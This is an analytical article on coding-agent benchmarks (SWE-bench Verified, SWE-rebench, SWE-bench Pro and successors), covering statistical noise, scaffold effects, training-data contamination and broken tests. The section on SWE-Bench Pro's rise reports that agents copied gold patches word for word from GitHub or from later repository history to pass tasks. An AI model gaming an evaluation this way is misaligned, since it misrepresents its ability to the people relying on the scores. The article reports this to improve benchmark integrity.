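| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 482 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 | 19 |

Opus 5, in first place, resolved three more tasks than DeepSeek, in second. The evidence that Opus 5 is better is strongest if it resolved every task DeepSeek did, plus those three. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all three tasks would favour the same model one time in four, as often as three coin tosses land the same way. The evidence is weaker if each model resolved tasks that the other failed. Four more models scored between 95.0% and 95.6%, so only ten tasks separate first place from seventh.

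Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. In a 2026 talk about SWE-rebench, Badertdinov said that a task every model solves can't help tell them apart, so such tasks make the benchmark effectively smaller.

The few tasks that still separate the leading models may also be poor measures of coding ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks much lower than the leaders, resolved 90% of the quickest tasks but only 43% of those estimated at one to four hours, so difficulty clearly affects its results. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolved all 45 tasks estimated at more than an hour, so all its failures were on shorter ones. Those failures may have more to do with the faulty tests that OpenAI found. If so, the order at the top partly depends on which model most often matches what those tests require, whether by guessing or from memorization.

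### SWE-rebench from month to month

The top scores on SWE-rebench are still well below the maximum. The leaders for each of three months are below, excluding finished products such as Claude Code. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Tasks from | Number | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 48 | Claude Opus 4.5, 63.3% | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), 61.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 60.0% |
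| January 2026 | 48 | Claude Opus 4.6, 51.7% or 52.9% | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), 51.7% | GPT-5.2 (medium), 51.0% |
| February 2026 | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 65.3% | GPT-5.2 (medium), 64.4% | GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 (medium), 62.8% |

Opus 4.6 has two figures for January because two reports differ. AI-Radar (2026) lists Claude Code running Opus 4.6 at 52.9% and Opus 4.6 in the standard scaffold at 51.7%. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 itself at 52.9%. AI-Radar is probably right, because both reports pair the 52.9% with a pass@5 of 70.8%, and Claude Code had the highest pass@5 that month, according to the notes on SWE-rebench.

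The next batch, from spring 2026, includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but AI-Radar's report on it gives no scores.

Some models' rankings changed a lot within a month or two. Gemini 3 Flash ranked third of 29 entries in December and 26th of 34 in February. Opus 4.5 ranked first in December, but in January it scored 3 points below Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model from the same family.

Opus 4.6 seems to have improved enormously between January and February, from 51.7% (or 52.9%) to 65.3%. But so did every other model with a score for both months:

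| Model | January | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

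The average rise is nearly 16 points, so Opus 4.6 gained slightly less than the others. The tasks were new, and the February rule changes, such as dropping the step limit and revealing some function names, probably made them easier to solve. These scores don't show how much of the rise came from the new tasks and how much from the rule changes. Nebius also checks by hand that tasks are challenging enough, so the scores depend partly on its judgement that month.

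Luck in the choice of tasks could also explain much of the rise. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five attempts and 17 in none, so its results varied on only six. Its published standard error measures only this variation between runs, so it is just 0.66 points. If another month's set had included four more tasks that it always fails and four fewer that it always solves, its score would have been 7 points lower.

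Calculated as before, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 6 points for February and 7 for January, which had 48 tasks. The standard error of the change between the two months is therefore nearly 10 points, so a rise of 13.6 points is not very surprising even with the same model and rules. The rise would seem overwhelming to someone who looked only at the published errors of about 1 point.

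The gap between two models in the same month is a much better guide to their relative performance than scores from different months. According to AI-Radar, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 (medium) by 0.7 points in January and 0.9 in February, although both models' scores rose by more than 13 points between those months.

SWE-bench-Live adds little to the 2026 rankings because Microsoft's leaderboard opens by default on the old Lite subset. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of which hints help coding agents most, used 353 Live tasks, with GPT-5 as the weaker model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger. Those roles were part of the experiment's design and are not a ranking, but they match the order of Vals AI's results on Verified, where GPT-5 scored 69.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.4%.

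### Nineteen models on both benchmarks

Nineteen models appear both in Vals AI's Verified table and in SWE-rebench's February table. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Verified | Place | SWE-rebench | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1 | 62.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 2= | 65.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 2= | 62.8% | 3= |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 78.0% | 4 | 58.2% | 12 |
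| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 5 | 60.7% | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.4% | 6 | 62.7% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 7 | 64.4% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 8 | 52.5% | 16 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 9 | 54.6% | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.8% | 10 | 51.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 72.4% | 11 | 56.8% | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 12 | 62.8% | 3= |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 13= | 60.0% | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 13= | 58.5% | 11 |
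| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 15 | 58.7% | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6% | 16 | 60.9% | 7 |
| Devstral 2 | 62.8% | 17 | 48.8% | 18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 18 | 57.4% | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 19 | 33.3% | 19 |

The average falls from 70.7% to 57.5%, and the rank correlation is about 0.55, much lower than the 0.93 for the seven open models. The two organisations' settings don't quite match. For example, Vals AI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, while SWE-rebench ran it at medium. They also use different scaffolds, although both scaffolds are simple.

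The lower correlation is due in large part to a narrower range of ability. On SWE-rebench, 17 of the 19 models score between 51.9% and 65.3%. Without the two weakest models, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation drops to 0.38.

SWE-rebench also disagrees with itself. Eight of these models have January scores too, which allows three comparisons of the same models:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
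|---|---|
| SWE-rebench January and February | 0.76 |
| Verified and SWE-rebench February | 0.60 |
| Verified and SWE-rebench January | 0.45 |

The two months' rankings agree with each other slightly better than either agrees with Verified, as we would expect if some models really do better on one kind of benchmark. But with eight models, a few chance swaps in rank could produce these differences. A correlation of 0.55 would be good evidence that Verified ranks models wrongly only if the rankings from two sets of live tasks agreed much better than that.

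### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The 6-point standard error applies to one model's score. It overstates the uncertainty in comparing two models on the same tasks, because a month of hard tasks lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists such comparisons for SWE-bench, giving the share of tasks on which two agents had different results, which it calls discordance. The rates imply 250 tasks per comparison. In one case, GPT-5 mini resolved 62.4% with version 1.7.0 of mini-SWE-agent and 56.4% with version 2.0.0, with a discordance of 20.4%:

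| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Same with both versions | 199 |
| Resolved only with the old version | 33 |
| Resolved only with the new version | 18 |

The 199 tasks with the same result don't help to decide which version is better. The other 51 favour the old version by 15. If the versions were equally good, each of the 51 would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference would be about:

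√51 / 250 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

The 6-point drop is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would raise the standard error to 4.4 points, and the same drop would look like noise.

Discordance in the list ranges from 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to 28% for GLM-4.6 and GLM-5. This gives a rough idea of how large a gap has to be before it is convincing at the usual 95% level:

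| Tasks | Gap needed at 12% discordance | Gap needed at 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (SWE-rebench, January) | 10 points | 13 points |
| 57 (SWE-rebench, February) | 9 points | 12 points |
| 110 (SWE-rebench, spring 2026) | 6 points | 8 points |
| 500 (Verified) | 3 points | 4 points |
| 860 (SWE-rebench, all months) | 2 points | 3 points |

These figures are for single attempts. Averaging five attempts, as SWE-rebench does, removes some of the noise, so slightly smaller gaps are enough.

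Nebius's full set of 860 tasks could distinguish models with similar scores better than any single month's tasks, but it includes older tasks that newer models may have seen. Larger batches, like the one from spring 2026, also make the tasks less recent, but to a much smaller degree.

### The scaffold can move a model twenty places

Vals AI also tested GPT-5.5 in three scaffolds on Verified:

| Scaffold | Resolved rate | Place among 88 entries | Time per task | Cost per task |
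|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | 19th | 7 min 6 s | $1.36 |
| Codex | 76.4% | 37th | 1 min 49 s | $0.65 |
| Factory | 76.2% | 41st | 6 min 50 s | $1.13 |

mini-SWE-agent solved 31 more tasks than Codex, a 6-point gap that is too large to put down to chance even if the two agents had different results on 20% of tasks. Codex took about a quarter as long, so it may have scored lower because it did less work. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Factory took nearly as long as mini-SWE-agent and did no better than Codex.

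SWE-rebench's February results look similar. Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% in the standard scaffold, 62.8% in Junie and 58.4% in Claude Code. The highest score would rank first and the lowest seventeenth, but they differ by only about four tasks, and Claude Code was probably slightly ahead in January. Some of the lost tasks may have little to do with coding ability. Claude Code, Codex and Junie are built for use with a person present, and they sometimes stop to ask a question or wait for confirmation. Nobody answers in an automated test, so a run can end without a patch. If this happens on every attempt at one task, it lowers the score by 1.8 points, because there are only 57 tasks.

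Scores from developers combine results from different scaffolds. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on that model, gives Verified scores for seven models. Its developers ran GLM-5 in OpenHands with instructions tailored to it:

| Model | Score in the GLM-5 report | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 70.0% |
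| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1% | 67.6% |

GLM-5 is 1.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified in the developers' table, but 5 points behind in Vals AI's. The two tables come from different ways of running the benchmark, and the rank correlation between them is 0.72. This is about the same as the correlation between SWE-rebench's January and February rankings.

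Developers don't always use all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch AI expects such exclusions to have a negligible effect. That is probably true when models' scores are far apart, but including the missing tasks could erase a gap of a point or two.

### Which differences in rank are real

The order of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is a good example of noise on Verified. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported on a run by the SWE-bench team, which tested both models in mini-SWE-agent:

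| Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Lead of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores, Verified | 80.9% | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| SWE-bench team, Verified | 76.8% | 75.6% | −1.2 |
| Vals AI, Verified | 76.4% | 78.2% | +1.8 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 | 43.8% | 51.7% or 52.9% | +7.9 or +9.1 |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each score higher in some runs of Verified, so those results are no reason to prefer either model. The gap on SWE-rebench is larger, but still slightly below the 10 points needed to tell them apart with 48 tasks. Opus 4.6 may be better on new issues. A second month of scores for both models would have helped settle this, but SWE-rebench has no February score for Opus 4.5.

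February had 57 tasks, so a gap of 9 to 12 points was needed to separate two models, and Opus 4.6 was not clearly better than GPT-5.2, GLM-5 or most of the others in the top 20. It was clearly better than Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are also near the bottom on Verified. First place needs extra caution because the top result among 34 entries usually reflects some luck as well as skill.

The MiniMax models are the best candidates for a real change in rank. On Verified they are nearly level with GPT-5.2, but on SWE-rebench they were well behind it in all three months:

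| Tasks | GPT-5.2 | MiniMax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Vals AI | 75.8% | M2.1, 74.8% | 1.0 |
| Verified, Vals AI | 75.8% | M2.5, 74.2% | 1.6 |
| SWE-rebench, December | 59.4% (medium) | M2.1, 37.3% | 22.1 |
| SWE-rebench, January | 51.0% (medium) | M2.5, 39.6% | 11.4 |
| SWE-rebench, February | 64.4% (medium) | M2.5, 54.6% | 9.8 |

The January and February gaps are each borderline, but the gaps are in the same direction on three separate sets of tasks, and December's is too large to be luck alone. MiniMax stands out among 19 models partly because it was found by looking for the largest differences, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. Gemini 3 Flash has a similar drop in the February table, but it came third in December, so its low rank in February may well be chance.

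If the MiniMax gap is real, the rankings don't show what causes it. The MiniMax models may remember more of Verified, may have trained on tasks that resemble it, or may work poorly with SWE-rebench's scaffold. Running MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.2 on both sets of tasks in one scaffold would at least rule out the scaffold as the cause.

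## Other ways to keep the answers unseen

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench rely on recent issues, so their tasks lose their protection as models with later training cutoffs come out. Other benchmarks try to keep fixes out of training data for longer:

| Method | Why a model shouldn't have seen the fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recent issues | The fix came after the training cutoff | Someone has to keep collecting tasks |
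| Restrictive licences | Model developers may avoid the code for legal reasons | The code is still public |
| Private repositories | Only the owner has the code | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Newly written tasks | Nobody has published a fix | Engineers have to write every task, solution and test |

SWE-bench Pro combined restrictive licences with private code. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, partly because models recalled less of it than of SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because so many of the tasks were faulty.

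### Licences and bought code

The data company Scale AI released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks? | Are the fixes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Everyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale AI | Yes, in the repositories |
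| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Scale AI | No |

The open-source repositories have copyleft licences such as the GPL. Anyone may use and change GPL code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence. Permissive licences such as MIT require little more than credit. Deng and colleagues argue that companies have a legal reason to leave copyleft code out of their training data, and Scale Labs calls the licence a "legal deterrent" on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page.

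The GPL is weak protection. GPL code is as easy to download from GitHub as Django is, and outsiders can rarely check what a company trained on. If courts decide that training on such code is legal whatever the licence, the GPL will no longer deter companies from doing it.

Scale AI's held-out tasks are hidden, but their fixes are in public repositories. The tasks can still show whether developers have tuned their agents to the public tasks, which is why Scale AI holds them out.

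The commercial set is much better protected because Scale AI bought the code from startups and never published it. In early runs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The standard errors of these differences are just under 3 points, so GPT-5's drop is too large to be chance, but Opus's may not be. Neither drop shows that the models remembered public fixes, because startup code differs from popular open-source projects and the tasks may be harder.

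With Pro, Deng and colleagues also tried to correct other weaknesses of Verified. They left out very small fixes, so the average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, and they limited each repository to about 100 tasks. People rewrote the issue texts and added lists of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where necessary, they gave the names of functions and classes that the tests use.

### From 23% to 80% in eight months

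On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended Pro's public set, but warned that it was "not perfect". By July the best score on that set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Part of the 57-point rise came from changes in how people ran the test. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score in Scale AI's early runs, but Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, so about a third of the rise required no new model. Some results on Scale Labs' page come from runs with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, and others from runs with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. GPT-5's reasoning setting may have changed too.

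Some agents also copied the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents could find fixes in a repository's later history or download them from GitHub. Scale AI later found that one leading model had copied gold patches word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks are 16% of the public set. Neither a licence nor a training cutoff can prevent such copying.

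Because of such copying, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, in its coding agent index in mid-June. The switch raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### The July audit

OpenAI published its audit of Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. AI agents then examined each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%).

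OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: tests that require unstated details, task descriptions that leave out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) ran an independent check in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two AI models compare each task's text with its tests, and flagged a task only if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable fixes. They flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks and 23% of Verified's. The human-written requirements evidently didn't solve the problem, perhaps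 because larger changes have more details that a test can require.

Agents can still pass some of the broken tasks. For about 69 of them, the fault engineers chose most often was weak tests, which make a task easier. If the other 180 had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 75.4%, so an agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 36 of them.

### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the public tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults. Where a task's text left something out, they added it and kept the tests as they were. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its gold patch, then had to solve the new version from the text alone.

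| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| Grading program or software environment | 247 |
| Tests require something the text doesn't state | 141 |
| Tests too weak | 34 |
| Text gives away the solution | 22 |
| Text contradicts the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

The total of 480 tasks (66%) is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, but half of it comes from technical problems with grading, many of which needed only small changes. In 156 tasks (21%), the tests required something that the text left out or contradicted. That share is fairly close to the 25% that OpenAI's engineers called broken for reasons other than weak tests.

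In one repaired task, agents have to list the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as found, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the correct answer in the hidden test was `Sample`. No agent had solved the task, but all five systems tested did after the instructions were changed to include removing `.app`.

Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the repaired set, all but four tasks. The repair team worked partly by studying failures by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may have helped those two models a little. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models they tested, and that blocking the internet during a test doesn't remove what a model learned in training. They improved the grading of Pro, but its public fixes are as exposed as before.

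### Unseen tasks can still be unfair

Keeping a fix out of training data and grading it fairly are separate problems. A task can have either fault, both or neither:

| | Tests accept any correct fix | Tests demand unstated details |
|---|---|---|
| Model has seen the fix | Success may come from memory, as with the Django username bug | Memory may be what gets the model through, as with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task |
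| Model hasn't seen the fix | The result reflects the model's skill | A capable model may fail |

Remembering fixes raises a model's score and unfair tests lower it, so a benchmark with both faults can produce a believable score for the wrong reasons. Unfair tests also increase the advantage of remembering fixes. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks have unfair tests, and two equally skilled models can each solve 80% of the fair ones. The first model hasn't seen any fixes and fails all the unfair tasks, so it scores 56%. The second remembers enough to pass half of them and scores 71%. If all the tests were fair, both might score about 80%.

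### Would live benchmarks have the same faults?

Probably, and perhaps more of them. Live benchmarks also take their tests from pull requests, and nobody adds a full list of requirements to the issue texts as Scale AI did. Software engineers don't seem to have audited either SWE-bench-Live or SWE-rebench as thoroughly as OpenAI audited Pro. The closest evidence comes from AI checks of similar tasks:

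| Tasks | What the check looked for | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 | Tests that reject reasonable fixes | 35% |
| SWE-Gym, 2,265 | Tests that reject reasonable fixes | 48% |
| SWE-rebench, sample of 5,000 | Vague texts, or tests too strict or too weak | 66% |

The result for SWE-Gym, whose tasks also come from GitHub, is from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). The AI auditors could count a task as unfair only if they wrote another fix that they considered valid and showed that the tests rejected it. They did this for 1,091 tasks. Whether each fix was reasonable is still a model's opinion, but two groups of models agreed on 963 of them.

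The SWE-rebench figure is less certain. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) introduces a program that learns from earlier human labels. The program rejected 3,276 of the 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks in the sample. On other Python tasks, it had wrongly rejected 2.5% of clear issue texts and 21% of fair tests. If its error rates were the same here, at least half of the sample would be faulty. However, other checkers rejected between 2,140 and 4,124 of the same tasks. The sample is also larger than the SWE-rebench leaderboard set, so most of it must come from the collection meant for training agents. The leaderboard tasks go through extra checks and may be better.

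Some of SWE-bench Pro's faults should be rarer in live benchmarks, which mostly leave the issue text unchanged. Rewriting an issue can introduce a contradiction or reveal part of the solution. SWE-rebench also tells agents some of the function names its tests use.

Human review may cost less than its absence suggests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts the cost at about $100 per task, so checking SWE-rebench's spring batch of 110 tasks would cost about $11,000. Review would also take time, but a delay of a few weeks would matter much less than using old issues.

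### Tasks that engineers write from scratch

When it withdrew its recommendation of Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this:

| | DeepSWE | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Datacurve | Toptal |
| Tasks | 113 | 100 |
| Repositories | 91 | 87 |
| Programming languages | 5 | 11 |
| Grading | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
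| Top scores | Four models between 71.4% and 72.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 63.7% |
| Public tasks | All | 24 |

Both use mostly open-source repositories but require changes that the projects never made. In one DeepSWE task, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the agent has to extend the small programming language ABS so that `value[start:end:step]` selects every second or third item of a list. A model may have been trained on the ABS code, but it can't have learned this change from the project's history.

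DeepSWE uses its own tests rather than taking them from GitHub. According to Epoch AI, they check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve used an AI judge to compare 30 DeepSWE tasks with 30 from Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and DeepSWE's 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that result, but *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also favors DeepSWE. Its quality check accepted 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 461 of Pro's 731. It also accepted 278 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, so tests taken from GitHub aren't always as bad as Pro's.

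*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark. Its requests have a median length of 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Each task has a list of weighted requirements, typically about ten. An agent that meets requirements worth 85% of the marks normally scores 0.85, but if it misses one marked as essential, its score might be capped at 0.60. On 14 tasks it gets zero if it breaks certain basic rules, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. The 67.3% is therefore an average mark, not a resolved rate, and isn't comparable with the scores on DeepSWE or Verified.

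The two benchmarks give very different results for the same models. On DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within a point, or about one task, of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Gemini scores 40.0% and DeepSeek between 32% and 34%. Anyone can download DeepSWE from Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, so developers could have trained on it or on similar tasks. But the scaffolds and grading also differ, and Toptal chose its final tasks because they were difficult for current models.

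Choosing difficult tasks can let in some that only look difficult because their tests are unfair. Toptal guards against this by having a senior engineer check every task. For 35 tasks, there is also a different correct solution that the grader has to accept. For the other 65, outsiders have less evidence that the grader would accept an unexpected but correct approach.

Writing tasks this way is slow. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 17 of them have work in the final 100 tasks. The tasks also reflect what these engineers thought to ask for, while a live benchmark uses problems that people reported.

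### What outsiders can't check

Researchers found the faults in Pro because they could inspect its public set. Scale AI's repair covers only that set. If 30% of the 276 commercial tasks are also broken, that would be about 83 tasks that nobody outside Scale AI could identify. Unfair tests might explain part of GPT-5's lower score on the commercial set.

Outsiders can't reproduce the scores on private tasks either. On Pro's public set, CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. With a private set, people have to trust the company that owns it, which may have commercial reasons to prefer a particular result.

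As a compromise, Toptal publishes 24 tasks with their graders and keeps 76 private, so outsiders can check only a small sample. If ten of the 100 tasks were faulty and Toptal had picked the public ones at random, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that all 24 public tasks were sound.

Private tasks don't stay completely private once testing starts. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the benchmark's owner has to send it the request and parts of the code. The owner can withhold the gold patch and hidden tests, but the developer could keep what it receives, along with the model's attempts, unless it has agreed not to.
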